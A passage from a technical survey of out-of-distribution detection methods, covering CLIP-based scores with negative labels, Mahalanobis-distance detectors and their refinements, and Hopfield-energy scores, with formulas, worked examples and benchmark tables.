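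Ming and colleagues also compared text vectors with class means computed from images, using the same CLIP image encoder. On ImageNet, MCM averaged an AUROC of 90.8%, while Mahalanobis distance to the image means averaged 73.1%. The image means did better when the OOD images had the same backgrounds as the known bird photographs but contained no birds, with an FPR95 of 2.2% compared with 5.9% for MCM. Using labelled images to train a linear classifier on CLIP's image features can also work better than using them in a Mahalanobis detector. With logit energy as the score, such a classifier averaged an AUROC of 92.3% on ImageNet.

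### Negative labels

MCM compares an image only with the known class names, so an unfamiliar object can still match one of them well. Text makes it possible to add alternatives cheaply, because a user can name thousands of other things without collecting a picture of any of them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, took nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and kept the 10,000 least similar to the known class names. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the total weight that falls on known names:

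S(x) = Σ_known exp(s/T) / (Σ_known exp(s/T) + Σ_negative exp(s/T))

A single unsuitable word can ruin this score, because at T = 0.01 a word whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's receives almost 150 times as much weight. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the negative words into groups, compute a score with each group, and average the results. With 100 groups, one unsuitable word can lower the average by at most 0.01.

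The selection rule accepts some unsuitable words because it ignores the 5% of known names closest to each candidate, a step meant to keep a few odd class names from dominating. A word may therefore be almost synonymous with several ImageNet classes and still qualify. *NegRefine* (2025) reports that the detector may reject a known image when a negative label names a subcategory of the image's class, because CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarity than general ones. Proper nouns from WordNet also cause errors. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, instead uses a language model to generate candidates and discards those too similar to a known category.

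Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for unsuitable words statistically. They assume that a fraction a of the word list resembles known classes. The average weight of the true negatives is then

(average over the list − a × average over known-like words) / (1 − a)

They estimate the second average by adding slight noise to the text vectors of the known classes. The fraction a is unknown, and they set it to 0.5. On ImageNet, their tests gave these averages over four OOD datasets:

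| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% | 90.8% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 94.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | 22.4% | 94.5% |

These gains are largest when the word list covers the kinds of input the detector will encounter. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's FPR95 rose to 48.1%, worse than that of MCM, which uses no negative labels. On iNaturalist's plants and animals, it rose from 1.9% to 65.4%, probably because a list of common words contains few species names.

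Negative labels also make a detector more robust to changes in style. A cartoon dog may match the word "dog" only weakly, but it matches most unrelated words even less. Peng and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions, as the known data. The FPR95 was 76.7% for MCM and 20.6% for NegLabel.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues try to get more information from CLIP's image encoder by averaging MCM scores over several layers. They choose the combination of layers whose scores on ID images have the lowest entropy, or are most concentrated. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, this lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet from 42.3% to 30.7%, although it raised FPR95 on one of the two scene datasets from 37.4% to 45.6%. Similar averaging hardly changed the results of image classifiers with ordinary supervised training.

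*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) found that low entropy was a poor guide to the best layers for microscope images of tissue. The paper also argues against keeping only the best text match, since two images can have the same highest similarity at every layer but match the other descriptions differently. Its detector keeps the similarities to all descriptions at several layers, adds a compressed image vector, and fits one Gaussian to the result. With the medical image-text model UniMed-CLIP, the detector reached an AUROC of 87.5% on near-OOD tissue images, well above detectors that keep only the best match. However, a Gaussian fitted to the image features alone outperformed it with BioMedCLIP, another medical image-text model.

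## Gaussian models of the classes

Modelling each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a covariance matrix, leads to the Mahalanobis distance. This distance divides the deviation from the class mean in each direction by the typical spread in that direction, so it suits classes whose features vary more in some directions than in others.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a score for trained classifiers. Their model has one mean μₖ per class but a single covariance matrix C for all classes. To estimate C, they subtract from each training feature vector hᵢ the mean of its own class, written μ₍ᵢ₎, and average the products:

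C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)(hᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)ᵀ

The diagonal of C holds the variance of each feature within the classes, and the other entries record which features vary together. The score is minus the smallest squared distance to a class mean:

S(x) = −minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

In the running example, suppose the features are uncorrelated, with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. R differs from the mean of class A by 5 along the first axis and by 1 along the second, so its squared distance is 5²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 10.25.

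| Query | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| P (typical of A) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Q (weak, ambiguous) | 10 | 6.25 |
| R (far beyond A) | 26 | 10.25 |

P is the most familiar by both distances. The Mahalanobis distance gives much more weight to deviations along the second axis, where the features hardly vary. R's deviation of 1 along that axis contributes 4 to the squared distance, while its deviation of 5 along the first axis contributes only 6.25.

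The distance is also a measure of probability density. For a Gaussian class,

log p(h | k) = −½ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ) − ½ log det(2πC)

The last term is the same for every class and every input, so the score ranks each input by its density under the class that fits it best.

### Why all classes share one covariance

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by a connection with the softmax. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given h is proportional to πₖ p(h | k), where πₖ is the share of class k in the data. Expanding the squared distance gives hᵀC⁻¹h − 2μₖᵀC⁻¹h + μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the class probabilities are a softmax over

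zₖ = μₖᵀC⁻¹h − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

These values are linear in h, like the logits of a classifier. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would not cancel, and a linear layer could not produce the same probabilities. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow a Gaussian model with a shared covariance.

The inference is weak, because many other models also lead to a softmax. Class probabilities depend only on the ratios between class densities, so multiplying all the densities by the same function of h leaves the form of the classifier unchanged but can completely change which inputs have a low density. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This supports the model near the boundaries between classes, but a detector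 also needs the density to be accurate far from all the classes.

A more practical reason for sharing a covariance matrix is that each class has too little data. An ImageNet class has about 1,200 training images, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so a covariance matrix estimated from that class alone would have no inverse. The shared matrix uses all 1.2 million images. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the model further by keeping only the variance of each feature, which needs far less memory but ignores all correlations.

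Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance implausible. Logits are inner products, so training tends to spread each class outwards from the origin along its own direction, which gives classes in different directions different covariances. If class A has variances of 4 and 0.25 in the running example, class B should by symmetry have variances of 0.25 and 4. Pooling the two classes gives a variance of 2.125 along both axes, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into a rescaled Euclidean one. Queries at (7, 0) and (4, 3) would then be equally far from class A, whereas their squared distances under class A's own covariance would be 2.25 and 36.

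### The original pipeline and its reduction to one layer

The full detector of Lee and colleagues did more than measure a distance in the last feature layer. It first perturbed the input to raise its score:

x̂ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ S(x))

The detector shifts each pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the image's score. This helps if the scores of ID images rise more than those of OOD images. The detector also computes a score at the end of every block of the network, with separate means and a separate covariance for each. It then adds up these scores with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD validation images.

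These additions accounted for much of the performance. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN's house numbers, Lee and colleagues report these results:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
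| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

ODIN is the detector of Liang and colleagues, which combines input perturbation with a high softmax temperature. It clearly beat the plain Mahalanobis score.

For the main results, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test images. They also tried tuning without OOD images, using adversarial examples instead, which are known images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, this lowered the ResNet's AUROC on SVHN from 98.4% to 84.4% and raised its FPR95 from 8.1% to 58.1%. Much of the detector's advantage on this pair of datasets thus came from tuning on images from the OOD dataset used in the test.

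According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since switched to the penultimate features alone. This version has no layer weights or input perturbation, so it has no settings to tune. From here on, "Mahalanobis score" refers to this version.

*MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) again uses several layers, but without fitted weights. It scales the features of each chosen layer to length 1, joins them into one long vector, and fits a single Gaussian model to the result. The model's covariance also describes how the layers vary together. Suppose two layers each contribute one feature with a variance of 1, and these features have a correlation of 0.9 within a class. A detector that adds up the separate squared distances gets 4.5 for both a deviation of (1.5, 1.5) and one of (1.5, −1.5). The joint squared distances are 2.4 and 45, because the two features rarely move in opposite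 directions.

The longer vector makes the covariance harder to estimate. Hossain and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix in a proportion computed from the training data. They choose layers by looking for sharp drops in the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, so the only setting to choose is the number of layers. Their near-OOD tests include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. Both datasets contain ImageNet classes, so OpenOOD would count their images as in-distribution.

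### Which directions carry the signal

The eigenvectors of C split the squared distance into separate contributions. If aⱼ is the deviation from the class mean along the j-th eigenvector and λⱼ is the variance there, then

squared distance = Σⱼ aⱼ² / λⱼ

Directions with little variance therefore have a large effect on the score. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured this effect in a 512-feature ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The nine directions with the largest variance gave an AUROC of 88.1% for detecting SVHN images, while the other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than the 93.9% for all directions. In a similar split that ignored the class means, a classifier using the nine directions with the largest variance reached an accuracy of 94.1%, but one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. The detector therefore relied mostly on information that contributes little to classification.

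Kamoi and Kobayashi then fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the classes, and the AUROC was also 93.9%. For this pair of datasets, using class means did not measurably improve detection with the Mahalanobis score.

Class information matters much more when the unfamiliar images resemble the known ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. A single Gaussian without classes reached an AUROC of only 52.9%, compared with 75.0% for the Mahalanobis score. The useful directions here were those with the largest variance, and using only the top 76 raised AUROC to 79.7%, although the researchers chose the number of directions by searching over the test results.

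Which directions are useful for detection also depends on the network, so a fixed rule for discarding directions is unlikely to suit every network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on large pretrained image models. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions for good detection, others needed most of the directions, and one vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions.

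### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues attribute the weak near-OOD results to the many directions in which ID and OOD inputs look alike. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, OOD images deviated more than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance but about equally in all the others. Those other directions still made up a large part of the total distance, and random variation in them hid the difference.

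Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. Let dₖ be the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k, and let d₀ be the squared distance to a global Gaussian, whose mean μ₀ and covariance C₀ describe all the training features regardless of class. The score is

S(x) = −minₖ (dₖ − d₀)

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the density of the best-fitting class and that of the training data as a whole. The two Gaussians are nearly the same in directions that do not distinguish the classes, so their contributions in those directions cancel.

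Ren and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two known classes have means of −1 and 1, and OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3. All the other features have a mean of zero for every input. An OOD input is about 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But the 1,023 uninformative features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. This variation limits AUROC to 83.1%. Subtracting d₀ removes nearly all of this variation and reduces the useful difference only from 64 to about 56, so the relative score separates OOD inputs from known-class inputs perfectly.

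On real data, the gain depends on how the network learned its features. Ren and colleagues tested images, short text requests and DNA sequences, with these AUROC values:

| Known data and OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
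| Requests of known and unknown types | BERT, pretrained only | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| Requests of known and unknown types | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| DNA of known and unknown bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% |

BERT is a language model, and for the last row Ren and colleagues pretrained it separately on DNA. They suggest that fine-tuning usually removes the features that known and unknown inputs share, so the global Gaussian has little to correct. The bacteria are an exception. Janiak and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where the relative score helped most with models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes.

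The subtraction also makes some large deviations impossible to detect. The global covariance is C₀ = C + B, where B is the covariance of the class means around μ₀. If a vector u is orthogonal to all the differences between class means, then Bu = 0, and moving h by Cu changes dₖ and d₀ by the same amount. The relative score therefore stays the same however long u is. With m features and K classes, there are at least m − (K − 1) independent directions of this kind, or 503 for 512 features and ten classes.

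In the running example with equally common classes, moving a query by (16, 1) does not change its relative score. The point (20, 1.5) therefore gets the same score as P, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 73 and P's is 1. The relative scores are −0.39 for P, −1.35 for R and −5.13 for Q. P still ranks first, but R is now close behind because it is also far from the global mean, so subtracting d₀ cancels most of its distance.

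Results for a ResNet-50 fit this analysis. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at least 1,049 independent directions have no effect on its relative score. In Müller and Hein's tests, switching from the plain to the relative score lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 61.2%. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and all five test sets, FPR95 fell only slightly, from 42.5% to 41.8%.

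Adjusting the covariance itself can also improve near-OOD detection. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its adjustment raised the average near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.8% to 79.8% with a ResNet-18. The adjustment also improved the relative Mahalanobis score.

### Testing the Gaussian assumptions

The Mahalanobis score works well with some networks and badly with others that are better classifiers. SwinV2-B, an image transformer, classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, but its FPR95 on NINCO is 58.2%. A ViT-B trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularization, has a lower accuracy of 84.5% but an FPR95 of only 31.3%. Müller and Hein looked for the cause in the score's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

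Their first test uses the lengths of the feature vectors. If h is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, the average of its squared length is tr(C) + ‖μ‖², where tr(C) is the sum of the variances. Their lemma limits how far the squared length is likely to stray from this average:

P( | ‖h‖² − tr(C) − ‖μ‖² | ≥ t ) ≤ Var(‖h‖²) / t²

The proof rotates the features so that they become independent, adds up the means and variances of their squares, and applies Chebyshev's inequality. If λⱼ is the variance and μⱼ the mean of the j-th rotated feature, then

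Var(‖h‖²) = Σⱼ (2λⱼ² + 4μⱼ²λⱼ)

If a Gaussian vector has 1,024 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so its length is about 32, give or take 0.7. Gaussian vectors with many features of similar variance therefore have nearly the same length.

The lemma is less informative if a few directions hold most of the variance, because the length can then vary considerably. Müller and Hein therefore also drew feature vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features. The lengths of these vectors varied little within each class. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied far more, within and between classes, and had heavy tails (extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian). For the augreg ViT-B, the real lengths behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

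The next test uses quantile plots. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training vector, projected the result onto one direction and divided by the standard deviation. They sorted these values and plotted them against the quantiles of a standard Gaussian. Gaussian data give a straight diagonal line. One value in a thousand from a standard Gaussian should exceed 3.09. If one in a thousand of the data values exceeds 5 instead, the tail is heavy and the curve bends away from the line. SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another image transformer, had heavy tails in all three directions tested, while the augreg ViT-B stayed close to the line. However, the plots pool all the classes, and a mixture of Gaussian classes with different variances also has heavy tails, so the plots don't show which of the two assumptions fails.

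A separate measure tests the shared covariance directly. It rescales the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, takes the squared difference between a class's variance and 1, and averages over all directions and classes. With Cₖ for the covariance of class k and A = C^(−1/2) (Cₖ − C) C^(−1/2), the average over directions is

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (m(m + 2))

A class with 50% more variance than the shared value in every direction would have a deviation of 0.5² = 0.25. Müller and Hein measured 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT-B. Class variances in SwinV2-B therefore typically differ from the shared variance by about 50%.

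### How feature length distorts the score

The length of the feature vector also affects the score directly. For SwinV2-B, inputs with longer vectors tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD, so OOD images with short vectors were mistaken for ID.

Müller and Hein confirmed this by scaling the feature vectors of NINCO images but not those of the ID images. Doubling the OOD vectors reduced FPR95 to zero, and halving them raised it to about 100%. Even the zero vector counted as familiar, although no class has its mean there.

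The running example shows how this can happen. With variances of 4 and 0.25, the squared distance from Q to the mean of class A is 6.25. Doubling Q to (2, 2) increases this to 17, and halving it to (0.5, 0.5) reduces it to 4.06. The origin looks more familiar than Q, with a squared distance of 4, because it differs from the mean only along the axis where the features vary most. In a real network, the average squared distance of a training example from its own class mean equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. The zero vector is accepted unless its squared distance from every class mean is much larger than this average.

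Short feature vectors help to explain why the Mahalanobis score can fail to detect very simple images. Images with little variation tend to activate a network weakly, which makes their feature vectors short. NINCO comes with 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours, as basic checks. Müller and Hein count a check as failed if FPR95 is 10% or more. The Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 with ConvNeXtV2, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT that had CLIP-style pretraining.

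The explanation is less complete for natural photographs. Across a range of models, NINCO images often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, which should make them easier to detect. Short vectors can explain why a detector misses particular NINCO images, but not a general difference between the two datasets. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found longer vectors for ID images on their ImageNet network, so a detector cannot safely rely on unfamiliar images having either longer or shorter vectors.

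### Mahalanobis++

To fix this, Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length 1, as the KNN detector does. Mahalanobis++ estimates the class means and the shared covariance from the scaled vectors, scales each new input's vector the same way, and applies the usual formula. For SwinV2-B, the deviation between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the quantile plots moved closer to a straight line.

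More similar variances also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ID test images, the plain score rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ rejected images from 728. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so rejecting 5% of them at random would affect about 920 classes. False alarms are therefore still concentrated in some classes, even with Mahalanobis++.

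Müller and Hein tested the method on 44 ImageNet models and five OpenOOD test sets:

| FPR95 | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 44 models, five test sets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Average over 44 models, NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B, NINCO only | 58.2% | 31.3% |

The number of failed checks on synthetic images fell to 0 of 17 for all three models above. Scaling also lowered the relative score's average FPR95 over the five test sets from 41.8% to 38.9%. One ResNet-50 with contrastive training had an unusually large improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the average improvement is still about 6.6 percentage points without it.

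Three of the 44 models got worse:

| Model | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Mahalanobis++ FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B with augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L with augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |

On this diagnosis, scaling should not help the two ViTs, because their feature lengths already vary little and show no correlation with the score. For ViT-B, the variance deviation stayed at 0.05 after scaling. The benefit of scaling can depend strongly on fine-tuning, however. Another model, augreg2, started from the same pretrained network as the augreg ViT-B but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. Its feature lengths varied strongly, and scaling lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

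The ordinary ResNet-50 does not fit this explanation. Scaling improved its FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. This suggests that its feature lengths help identify images that are plainly different, and that scaling discards this information. In the running example, scaling likewise removes the difference in length that distinguishes R from P.

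The fit of the shared covariance is also an imperfect predictor of detection performance. EVA02-B, another image transformer, has a variance deviation of 0.21 and an FPR95 of 25.5% with the plain score. A ViT-B called miil has a smaller deviation, 0.12, but a much higher FPR95, 47.1%. Müller and Hein's tests show convincingly that scaling helps most networks, but a better Gaussian fit can only partly explain why.

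Other researchers have made small changes to Mahalanobis++. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix so that it has an inverse. The variances of unit-length vectors add up to at most 1, so with 2,048 features they average less than 0.0005, and even this small addition matters in the directions with the least variance. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a detector for tissue images that measures the distance to the class the network predicts instead of the nearest class. Each class can then have its own threshold, which partly compensates for unequal variances. Kim and Yoon add a term for how much an input's distances to the classes vary.

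Janiak and colleagues treat scaling as a matter of degree. They replace h with

h / ‖h‖^β

where β = 0 gives the plain Mahalanobis score and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The direction stays the same, but the length becomes ‖h‖^(1−β). With β = 0.5, the lengths of P and R shrink from 4.03 and 9.06 to 2.01 and 3.01, so R remains longer than P but by a smaller factor.

The best β differed considerably between models and datasets. To choose it, Janiak and colleagues try a range of values. For each one, they calculate the local intrinsic dimension of the ID features, which is roughly the number of directions in which a point's neighbours spread out, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. They pick the β with the lowest product of the two, and report that this usually works better than either β = 0 or β = 1. Choosing β for a network this way requires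 no OOD images, although they found the rule by comparing the features of many networks with those networks' OOD results.

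## Associative memory and the Hopfield energy score

An associative memory keeps individual vectors, called stored patterns, instead of condensing each class into a mean and a covariance matrix as a Gaussian model does. It compares a new vector, the query, with each stored pattern. It was originally meant for recall, which turns a damaged or partial query into the stored pattern it most resembles. An energy function assigns a number to every state, with minima at or near the stored patterns. An update rule then changes the query to lower its energy until it reaches a minimum. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes this as gradient-like descent on an energy landscape.

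A detector needs only the energy. A query that resembles a stored pattern starts close to a minimum, so its energy is low before any update, and the negative of that energy can serve as a score. The idea dates to the paper that introduced the model, *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), which listed "familiarity recognition" among the network's properties.

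### The 1982 network

Hopfield's network consists of m neurons, each with a value of +1 or −1. A state q is therefore a list of m signs, and so is each of the N stored patterns x₁, …, x_N. The network stores the patterns in a matrix of connection strengths:

J = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with zeros on the diagonal

Two neurons have a positive connection if they agree in most patterns and a negative one if they mostly differ. The energy of a state is

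E(q) = −½ qᵀJq

The network updates one neuron at a time by adding up the other neurons' values, weighted by their connections to that neuron, and setting the neuron to the sign of the sum. Pham (2026) explains in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that no such step can raise the energy, so the network eventually settles.

Suppose a network of four neurons stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and receives the query (1, 1, −1, 1), in which the last sign is wrong. The weighted sum for the last neuron is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so the neuron flips to −1. The query now equals the stored pattern, and the energy has fallen from 0 to −6. The inverted pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an energy of −6, because reversing every sign leaves qᵀJq unchanged. If this energy were used as a familiarity score, a picture and its negative would therefore get the same score.

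The states that lead to a given pattern form its basin of attraction. As more patterns are stored, they interfere with one another and their basins shrink. A network of m neurons can store up to about 0.14m random patterns, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Beyond this limit, recall fails for all the patterns at once. Even below it, the energy can have spurious minima, many of them mixtures of several patterns. Correlated patterns interfere more than random ones. This is a serious drawback for natural data, where, for instance, the feature vectors of one image class are much alike.

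### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, trace the low capacity to an energy that falls too slowly as a state approaches a pattern. Apart from constants, the classical energy is minus the sum of the squared inner products xᵢ·q. They replaced the square with a steeper function F:

E(q) = −Σᵢ F(xᵢ·q), for example with F(s) = sⁿ

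With 100 neurons, a state equal to a stored pattern has an inner product of 100 with that pattern and typically about 10 or −10 with an unrelated random pattern. For n = 2, the unrelated pattern contributes 1% as much to the energy as the matching one. For n = 4, it contributes 0.01% as much, so the memory can hold many more patterns before their combined interference matters.

The number of random patterns that the network can store grows in proportion to mⁿ⁻¹. Krotov and Hopfield also derive an approximate limit for recall without any errors:

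N ≈ mⁿ⁻¹ / (2 (2n − 3)!! ln m)

The double factorial multiplies the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. For 100 neurons, the limit is about 11 patterns with n = 2, 360 with n = 3 and 7,200 with n = 4.

The steepness also affects what each stored vector represents. In another experiment, Krotov and Hopfield trained the memory's vectors on handwritten digits. With n at 2 or 3, many vectors contributed to each decision, and individual vectors did not look like digits. The learned vectors became prototypes of whole digits when n was large, because the best match dominated the sum. Designers of detectors based on associative memory similarly choose between averaging over many stored patterns and relying on the closest one.

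### The continuous energy and its update

Feature vectors have real-valued entries, so a detector needs an energy for continuous states. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, started from a dense memory with an exponential F, which earlier work had shown to store up to 2^(m/2) binary patterns. They took the logarithm of the sum and added a quadratic term:

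E(q) = −lse(β, Xᵀq) + ½ qᵀq + C

lse(β, s) = (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(βsᵢ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the query, a vector with m entries.
- X is the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns x₁, …, x_N, so Xᵀq lists the inner products sᵢ = xᵢ·q.
- β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. It controls how strongly the largest inner product dominates the sum, and has nothing to do with the exponent β that Janiak and colleagues apply to feature length.
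- C = (1/β) log N + ½M², where M is the length of the longest stored pattern. This constant is the same for every query and keeps the energy from becoming negative.

Ramsauer and colleagues added the quadratic term to keep the length of the state finite. Hopfield's original network does not need it, because a vector of m signs always has length √m. The term also gives the energy a simple geometric meaning. With only one stored pattern x,

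E(q) = −x·q + ½‖q‖² + ½‖x‖² = ½‖q − x‖²

which is half the squared distance to the pattern. With several patterns of equal length, the energy is a smoothed version of half the squared distance to the nearest one.

To derive the update, take the gradient of the energy, which is q − X softmax(βXᵀq). Subtracting the whole gradient from q gives

q_new = X softmax(βXᵀq)

The softmax produces N positive weights that add up to one, so the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that, with repeated updates, the energy converges to its value at a point where its gradient is zero.

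Suppose the memory in the running example stores the two class means (4, 0) and (0, 4), with β = 1. The inner products of P = (4, 0.5) with the means are 16 and 2, which gives class A a weight of 0.999999. A single update therefore moves P almost exactly to the mean of A. The same happens to R, so recall alone cannot reject an unfamiliar input. With β = 0.05, the weights for P are 0.67 and 0.33, and the update gives (2.67, 1.33). Further updates converge to (2, 2), the average of the two patterns.

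At a high β, the memory recalls single patterns, and at a low β it averages all of them. A group of similar patterns can also share an energy minimum near their average if the group is far enough from the other patterns. If the stored patterns are the features of training images, a class may form such a group, with a minimum close to its mean.

Recall in one step works for patterns that are well separated from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of xᵢ as

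Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − maxⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, with j ≠ i

and show that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as Δᵢ grows. The two class means have a separation of 16. For two members of class A at (4, 0) and (5, 0), the separation of the first is 16 − 20 = −4, because it has a larger inner product with the longer vector than with itself. The guarantees for recall therefore say little about memories filled with unnormalized image features. This does not rule out using the energy as a score, but an inner product is a questionable measure of similarity when vectors differ in length.

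The update is also a form of attention, the operation by which transformer networks pass information between parts of their input. Attention compares a query with a set of key vectors, turns the inner products into softmax weights, and uses them to average a set of value vectors:

output = V softmax(Kᵀq / √m)

The columns of K are the keys and those of V are the values. If both matrices equal X and β = 1/√m, this is exactly the Hopfield update. In a transformer, learned matrices usually make the keys and values different. Pham points out another difference, which is that the query in the memory is a state that can keep changing until it settles.

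### Hopfield energy as a score

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in a paper on memorizing in-distribution patterns, turned the continuous energy into a post-hoc detector. They describe the approach as "store-then-compare". The detector passes the training images through the network once and stores their penultimate features, sorted by class. When a new input arrives, the classifier predicts a class c, and the detector compares the input's feature vector h with the stored patterns of that class. If X_c is the matrix of these patterns, the Hopfield energy (HE) score is

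S_HE = lse(β, X_cᵀh)

The score omits the constant C and the quadratic term that appear in −E. It has the same form as the logit energy score, but it sums over the training examples of one class instead of the logits of all classes.

For the simplified score derived below, the software library pytorch-ood stores only images that the classifier labelled correctly (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she*). This keeps mislabelled images and the network's mistakes out of the memory. Bendale and Boult filtered the images for their class means in much the same way. The classifier's prediction also determines which stored patterns the detector uses for a new input. An image from a known class is therefore likely to get a low score if the classifier assigns it to the wrong class, even if it closely resembles its true class.

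The inverse temperature β sets how many stored patterns influence the score. As β grows, the score approaches the largest single inner product, so the detector becomes a nearest-neighbour method that measures closeness by inner product. As β approaches zero, every stored pattern counts equally.

### Expanding the score for small β

The simplified Hopfield energy (SHE) comes from the limit of small β. Let s₁, …, s_N be the inner products of h with the N stored patterns of the predicted class, and let s̄ be their average. Hofmann and colleagues first subtract (1/β) log N from the HE score, which turns the sum inside the logarithm into an average:

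(1/β) log [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(βsᵢ) ]

For small β, exp(βsᵢ) is approximately 1 + βsᵢ + ½β²sᵢ². The average in the brackets is then

1 + βs̄ + ½β² (average of sᵢ²)

Applying log(1 + u) ≈ u − ½u² and dividing by β gives

s̄ + (β/2) (average of sᵢ² − s̄²) + terms of order β²

The second bracket is the variance of the inner products. As β approaches zero, only s̄ remains, and the average of the inner products is the inner product with the average pattern:

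S_SHE = μ_c·h

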